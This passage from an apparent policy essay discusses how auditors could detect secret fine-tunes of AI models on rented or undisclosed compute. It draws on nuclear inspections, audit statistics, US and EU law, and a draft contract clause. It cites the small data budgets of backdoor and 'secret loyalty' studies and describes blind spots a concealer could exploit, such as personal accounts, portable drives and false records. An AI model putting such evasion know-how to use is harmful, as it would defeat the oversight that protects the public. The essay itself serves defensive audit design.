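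Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such a rule should be fairly easy to write for compute. The argument at OpenAI was about model designs, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A cloud provider's name and the number of hours rented are much less sensitive. A developer could give all staff written permission to tell the auditor where any training ran, through an approved channel, without telling a manager first.

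### What privacy allows

OpenAI's request to see its employees' phones raises the question of how far a company or an auditor can go with an employee's own account. A company can examine its laptops, expense claims, logins and download logs if it has told staff that it does so, but it has much less right to examine a server that an employee rents privately.

The law differs by place, so an auditor would need local advice. European data protection law requires an employer to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect no more than it needs. Regulators doubt that staff can freely consent when their employer asks. California generally bars employers from asking employees to hand over personal social media, a term the law defines broadly enough to include online accounts. But an employer may ask for material it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

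In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally prohibits a cloud company from giving a private auditor the contents of a customer's files without consent. The Act doesn't stop the company from telling a private party who the customer is or how much the customer used, but the company's own privacy promises and state laws may.

Searching everyone's private accounts is hard to justify, but asking one person a specific question may be acceptable. This weakens the case for making staff consent in advance to searches of their accounts at cloud companies before they can access the weights. A developer could more safely require staff to declare any outside machine on which they have put its weights, data or credentials, and ask for more only when it finds a reason in its own records.

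Suppose the download logs show that an engineer copied 900 gigabytes of weights to an unknown address. The auditor could ask the engineer to show the billing page for the week after the copy, with everything else hidden. If the page shows 64 accelerators running for five days, the auditor has grounds to ask what they did. If the engineer refuses, the developer can withdraw access to the weights without reading any private messages. This works only if the logs show the copy, so an employee who took the weights without leaving a trace would never be asked.

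### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more experience than anyone in checking whether a declaration leaves something out. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and in the 1980s the agency's inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, measured the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and found all of it there.

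After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader rights. They discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb by several methods, mainly with large electromagnetic machines at undeclared sites. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors hadn't visited. The earlier inspections had been accurate about what they covered. An auditor who checked every job on a developer's declared cloud account, but never asked whether it had another at the same provider, would make the same mistake.

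Governments had designed the inspections mainly to detect states removing material from their declared stocks. After Iraq, the IAEA began to ask whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1992 it found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match samples from its facilities, and asked to see two further sites. North Korea refused. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can sign in addition to their ordinary inspection agreements. The table lists some of its main provisions and possible equivalents for AI training.

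| Additional Protocol | Possible equivalent for AI training |
|---|---|
| States declare certain nuclear research even if it uses no nuclear material | Developers declare affiliates and partners that train models, even if they don't hold the developer's weights |
| States describe every building on a nuclear site | Developers list every account at each known provider |
| States report the manufacture and export of specialised equipment | Chip sellers and rental companies report what they supplied |
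| Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site | Auditors can open a billing system at a day's notice, or at once if they are already in the office |
| Inspectors wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium | Auditors search network logs for copies of the weights |

Under the protocol, the IAEA compares these longer declarations with trade data, satellite images and other information instead of having inspectors check everything in them, and it asks for access when something doesn't fit. It can eventually conclude that all nuclear material in a state with the protocol in force remained in peaceful activities, but without the protocol it concludes only that the declared material did. An auditor of AI training could likewise word its conclusion about a developer differently after searching for unlisted accounts.

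The better system still relies on tips. An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

### Why a fine-tune is harder to find than enrichment

Enriching uranium takes specialised machines that have few other uses, and uranium particles can stay on walls and equipment for years. A fine-tune, by contrast, runs on the same chips as ordinary commercial work. If those chips are rented, the provider gives them to the next customer when the rental ends, and the only traces may be records that the provider later deletes.

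Nuclear accounting also relies on material not being in two places at once. If a state takes 25 kilograms of uranium from a declared store, the store is 25 kilograms short. But if an employee copies a model, the original stays where it was, so a later count of the files won't reveal the copy. To detect it, an auditor needs a record of the copying itself.

An AI auditor has some advantages over a weapons inspector. A company can't expel inspectors from a country, and it has to worry about creditors, customers and courts. A developer may also have to bring the result of a secret fine-tune back into its own product, where the auditor can watch for it, whereas a state can keep a bomb in a bunker.

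Thresholds for large training runs don't transfer to fine-tunes, because a harmful fine-tune can be tiny. Nuclear inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what a first bomb might need. Baker and colleagues' scheme for AI also covers only large-scale work. A secret loyalty has no such minimum. Lamerton and Roger made theirs with a small add-on to the model and about 1.35 passes through their 60,000 conversations, and a simpler backdoor with a fixed trigger took fewer than 1,000 examples. The employee's five-day job on 64 accelerators would take at most about 2.8 × 10^22 operations if they are Nvidia H100s. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 360 times as many. A threshold low enough to include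 the employee's job would also include a huge number of harmless jobs.

### Sampling the vendors

An auditor who can't check everything can still calculate how much a partial check shows. Suppose the developer's ledger lists 400 vendors, and two of them host off-book compute under harmless-looking descriptions. The auditor picks 60 vendors at random and investigates each one well enough to find any such compute. The chance of finding at least one of the two is:

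1 − (340 ÷ 400) × (339 ÷ 399) ≈ 28%

To reach 95%, the auditor would have to investigate 311 vendors, more than three-quarters of the list. That number depends heavily on how many vendors are involved.

| Vendors hosting off-book compute | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 380 |
| 2 | 28% | 311 |
| 8 | 73% | 124 |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect widespread carelessness but a poor way to detect one hidden job. If all 60 sampled vendors are clean, the auditor can say with about 95% confidence only that fewer than 20 or so of the 400 host off-book compute.

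The figures are also correct only if the investigation never misses off-book compute. If it finds such compute only half the time, perhaps because a reseller's records don't name the final customer, the chance of success with 60 vendors falls from 28% to about 14%. Investigating all 400 would give a 75% chance, so no sample could reach 95%.

An auditor could check all 400 vendors with letters and database searches, which take little work, and then examine in detail those that own servers, changed their description recently or send round-number invoices. This would work better than choosing vendors at random. A random sample of the rest would still be worthwhile, because someone who is hiding a provider and knows the criteria will avoid meeting them. But none of these checks would find a provider that the developer has never paid, such as one that an employee paid with a personal card.

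### Estimating what is on neither list

A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many accounts are missing altogether. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then later checking what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose the developer's internal records list 180 accounts, its suppliers list 150, and 135 accounts are on both lists. The internal records therefore include 135 of the suppliers' 150 accounts, or 90%. If they include 90% of all accounts, the total is:

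180 ÷ 0.9 = 200, or equivalently (180 × 150) ÷ 135 = 200

The two lists together contain 180 + 150 − 135 = 195 different accounts out of an estimated total of 200, so about five are on neither. The usual margin of error on the total is about five either way, so the number of missing accounts could be anything from none to about ten.

An auditor could use this estimate to decide whether to keep looking. If only 90 accounts were on both lists, the estimated total would be 300, with 60 on neither list, and the auditor could not reasonably call the inventory nearly complete.

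The calculation assumes that an account missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. Carelessness can break this assumption even if everybody is honest. A large production account will probably appear on both lists, while a researcher's free trial may appear on neither, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

The estimate misses any account that one person hides from both lists. If an employee opens an account with a private email address and a personal card, it won't appear in the internal records or in the supplier's search for the developer's details. With ten such accounts on top of the 200, the internal list would still have 180 accounts, the suppliers' list 150 and the overlap 135, so the estimate would still be 200, as it would with a thousand hidden accounts. The same happens when leaders persuade a supplier to leave a cluster out of its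 reply.

A third list can sometimes expose the problem if the concealer doesn't control it. The auditor could use the developer's network logs to list the outside addresses that received copies of its weights. Suppose three of 20 such addresses belong to accounts on neither of the other lists. That is 15%, compared with the 2.5% the calculation predicted, so the auditor should stop relying on the estimate and investigate those three accounts. A copy that an employee carried out on a portable drive would be missing from the third list as well.

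## Whether auditors can look beyond what they are shown

An auditor needs the developer's logs and the suppliers' replies to check whether a list of machines is complete, and either the developer or the suppliers may refuse to provide them. In the embedded assessments of 2026, evaluators have only the access that a developer agreed to in a contract. The law could give auditors a stronger right to records, but so far it gives them very few rights that would cover rented servers.

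### What the law requires in December 2026

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual audits from 2028. They apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the year before. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the law goes a significant step further than those of California and New York.

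The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. But the audit covers compliance with only one section of the act, which mainly requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that quietly favoured one politician would probably not meet this definition.

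The framework might still help an auditor who is looking for hidden training, because developers must describe in it how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders. An engineer who copies the weights to a rented server and fine-tunes them has done both. An auditor could therefore argue that download logs and a list of cloud accounts are reasonably necessary. The developer could reply that the auditor needs only the security policy and some evidence that staff follow it. Nobody has tested either argument, because the first audits are more than a year away.

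The act defines affiliates broadly but uses the term only to add up revenue. From 2027, large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, which could help an auditor map a developer's corporate structure. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it would not have to name minority investors such as Amazon and Google, which also supply its compute.

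According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws rely mainly on what developers publish or report about themselves.

California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, and the benefit of doing so is modest. A court can consider the audit if somebody later sues over harm the model caused.

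The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access to the model and its source code. These powers have applied since August 2026.

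| Measure | Does it reach affiliates? | Does it mention compute? | Can an auditor or authority use it to demand cloud providers' records? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Only to add up revenue | Only to decide which models it covers, with fine-tuning included | No | No separate penalty, but up to $1 million for failing to have the required audit, then up to $3 million |
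| California SB 53 | Only to add up revenue | Only to decide which models it covers | No | It requires no audit. Penalties cover matters such as false statements and missing reports |
| California AB 1405 | No | No | No | The auditor must describe the gap in the audit report |
| California SB 813 | Only in the rules on auditors' independence | No | No | Nothing, because audits are voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | Only to add up revenue | Only to decide which models it covers | No | It requires no audit. Penalties cover matters such as missing reports |
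| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Not by name, since the duty falls on the model's provider | Yes, the documentation must cover the compute used for training | No | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the European fine could reach $1.5 billion, 500 times the maximum Illinois penalty for a repeat violation.

The Illinois and California laws also work poorly together. Illinois gives the auditor a right to materials and requires the audit report to describe what the auditor reviewed, but it doesn't specifically require a list of what the developer withheld. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access", but gives them no right to fill those gaps. It covers only audits of compliance with California law, so it may not apply to the Illinois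 audits.

Government authorities have other ways to reach a cloud company. A state attorney general who is suing a developer can subpoena a supplier's records, but by then someone already suspects wrongdoing. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives the Commission a broader power to demand information from other businesses that are likely to know about a suspected violation. A similar power in the AI Act would let the Commission demand information directly from a developer's cloud provider or a sister company.

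Congress could also change US rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside audits. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hasn't published the full text, so it isn't clear whether Illinois could later add a right to suppliers' records.

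### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. It will also work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Finally, it will set up an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed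 auditor or specify a single testing method.

None of the four commitments mentions compute, affiliates, suppliers or the auditor's access to records. An auditor could fulfil the third by testing the monitoring on the main cluster and finding that it works, even though that monitoring does not cover the employee who fine-tunes a model on 64 rented accelerators.

The board committee is the most useful part when an executive refuses to give an auditor a record, because the auditor can take the dispute to directors who don't run the company. The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, so they could adopt common rules on access without waiting for a legislature. Nvidia and Google, which supply AI chips, could commit to answering auditors' letters as well as being audited. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out a lot of computing power, didn't sign.

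### How financial auditors report a refusal

When evidence is missing, the international standard ISA 705 and its American counterpart, the PCAOB's AS 3105, require a financial auditor to change the opinion in the published report. The change depends on what the auditor knows and how much of the accounts the problem could affect.

| Situation | Financial auditor's opinion | Possible equivalent in an audit of AI training |
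|---|---|---|
| The auditor couldn't get some evidence, and the possible effect is material but limited | Qualified: the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effects | "The inventory is complete except that we could not check accounts at one provider" |
| The auditor couldn't get evidence, and the possible effect reaches much of the accounts | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion | "We cannot conclude whether undisclosed training took place" |
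| The auditor has evidence, and it shows that the accounts are badly wrong | Adverse: the accounts are not fair | "The inventory omits machines that the developer used for training" |

The rules are stricter when the company itself imposes the restriction. Under AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion if the company significantly limits the audit. Under ISA 705, the auditor first asks managers to lift the restriction, then raises it with the people who oversee them and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If the restriction stands and could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor should resign where that is practical and legal.

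Auditors of AI training can't borrow the idea of a "limited" effect from financial auditing, because it mostly depends on size. Suppose a developer refuses to let the auditor contact one provider that received 0.2% of its cloud spending. A financial auditor might consider that too small to matter, but at a large developer it could pay for several secret fine-tunes. An auditor of AI training should therefore give a separate opinion on each claim. The refusal wouldn't affect a conclusion that the listed clusters ran only declared work, but the auditor should disclaim an opinion on whether undisclosed training took place anywhere.

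A disclaimer hurts a listed company because others rely on the auditor's opinion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept accounts if the auditor had to limit the opinion for lack of evidence, and lenders often require audited accounts. AI developers don't face comparable pressure yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments build audit requirements into procurement and require frontier AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. They also want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Without such terms, a developer that received a disclaimer could switch to an auditor that asks for less.

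Illinois may already have adopted some of these rules. Its act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase American accountants use for their rulebook, which has the same kinds of modified opinion. But the drafters may have meant only good practice in general, and no settled standards exist for auditing AI safety.

### When a refusal is evidence

An auditor could go further than a disclaimer and treat the developer's refusal to show records as a sign that something is wrong. Courts sometimes draw this kind of conclusion, called an adverse inference, when a party withholds evidence it controls. Brundage and colleagues already treat gaps in a developer's compute records as a warning sign, and an adverse inference would apply the same reasoning to records that the developer has but won't show.

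How much a refusal proves depends on how often honest companies refuse. Suppose 2% of developers are hiding a training account, and 90% of those would refuse a request for supplier records. If 20% of honest developers would also refuse, to protect trade secrets, the chance that a developer who refuses is hiding something is:

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 8%

This is four times the starting figure, but most developers who refuse are still honest. Suppose the auditor offers to read the records on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and asks only for account names and hours. If the offer reduces refusals among honest developers to 2%, the chance that a developer who refuses is dishonest rises to about 48%. The auditor should therefore make the request as easy as possible to agree to before drawing any conclusion from a refusal, and should accept a reason that somebody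 can check, such as a foreign law.

The calculation also assumes that concealers refuse more often than honest companies do. A competent concealer might hand over a plausible false record instead, and then a refusal would count slightly in the developer's favour. An adverse inference is most useful for discouraging refusals, and it can't replace checking the records developers provide.

### A model access clause

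Until legislators act, auditors will have to get their rights by contract. The following draft covers the main gaps.

1. Entities covered. The clause binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who holds its unreleased weights or trains models for it. The developer won't send unreleased weights to anyone who hasn't accepted the clause in writing.
2. Suppliers. The developer authorises every company that sells, rents, lends or gives it computing capacity to answer the auditor directly about its accounts, hours, credits and hardware. The authorisation lasts until a year after the final audit report, and the developer can't withdraw it for a single supplier.
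3. New accounts. The developer tells the auditor about any new account, lease, loan or credit grant within five working days, and always before unreleased weights reach it.
4. Completeness statement. Every quarter, the chief executive and the heads of finance, infrastructure and security each sign a statement that the compute inventory is complete as far as they know, and describe how they checked. If it proves materially incomplete, the auditor can withdraw earlier conclusions and tell everyone who relied on them.
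5. Refusals. If the developer or a supplier refuses a record, the auditor offers to read it on site. If the refusal stands after ten working days, the auditor describes the record and the stated reason in the published report, and gives no opinion on undisclosed training.

The first item includes the rule on weights because a developer can't sign for its parent company. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek, could decline to be audited. Under the rule, an affiliate must accept the audit or do without the weights. A parent that controls the developer could still order it to hand over the weights, so the auditor should insist that the parent sign before the audit starts.

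The second item removes a supplier's excuse that it must protect its customer's confidentiality, but doesn't oblige it to reply. The developer has to add that obligation to its supply contracts. Some of these run for many years (Anthropic's deal with Amazon lasts until April 2036), so the developer would need to amend them instead of waiting for renewal. The ban on withdrawing the authorisation for one supplier stops an executive from cutting off the auditor's inquiries just as they reach the right company.

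Timing matters in the third item because the employee's job took five days, so under a simple five-day notice rule it could finish before the notice was due.

UK company law offers a model for the fourth item. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors have had to state that, as far as each is aware, the auditor has all the relevant information, and that they have taken the steps they should to make sure of this. A director who knowingly or recklessly makes this statement falsely commits a crime. A private contract can't create a crime, but a developer could give the clause some legal force by including it in its published safety framework. Illinois and California both penalise large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. The developer could later remove the clause, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

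The clause would do little to detect an employee acting alone, but that employee would be breaking the developer's rules, which makes it easier to respond once someone finds out.

### Objections to the clause

Developers will object first that compute records reveal trade secrets. A competitor who knew that a developer had just rented 50,000 accelerators for four months could guess that a new model was coming. But Anthropic's prospectus already names eight suppliers, with dates and amounts, so such information can sometimes be disclosed. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and firms that test their security. Illinois lets developers require on-site review and forbid auditors to copy materials or take notes. But an auditor can't match thousands of invoices against account records by reading them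 on a screen, so the developer should provide a computer on site where the auditor can run the comparison.

The security objection is more serious. A complete list of the places that hold a developer's weights would help a foreign intelligence service decide where to break in, and auditors may have weaker security than the developer. The list should therefore stay in the developer's building and contain no passwords or keys. The developer needs such a list anyway, since it can't protect copies it has lost track of.

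The clause limits the privacy risk because suppliers answer questions only about the developer's own accounts. Its rule on weights affects an employee's private server only if the employee puts the developer's model there, which most employers would forbid anyway. A reseller may still have to name other customers to answer fully. It could instead confirm the developer's share of the capacity and let the auditor check a sample on site.

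Foreign law can block a request. For more than a decade, China prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the audit firms of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law banning trading in a company's shares if inspectors couldn't examine its auditor for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in 2022, and that December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access. This suggests that governments will lift some legal barriers if keeping them would hurt their companies enough. It would be harder to put similar pressure on DeepSeek, which gives away the weights of some models and has no American share listing to lose. Where the law forbids disclosure, the auditor could use a local firm to read the records, as auditors of international groups do, or report that the affiliate is outside the audit's boundary.

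The last objection is that the clause would lead to surveillance of researchers. To comply, a developer has to record who copies weights and who opens accounts, and managers could use the same records to see which employees talk to outsiders. After OpenAI's dismissals of three safety researchers, some staff may take that risk seriously even if the dismissals were justified. For security, developers already need to log who copies their weights, so the clause adds less monitoring than it might seem. It should still forbid the developer from using the auditor's questions or findings to identify people who have spoken to evaluators, regulators or journalists.
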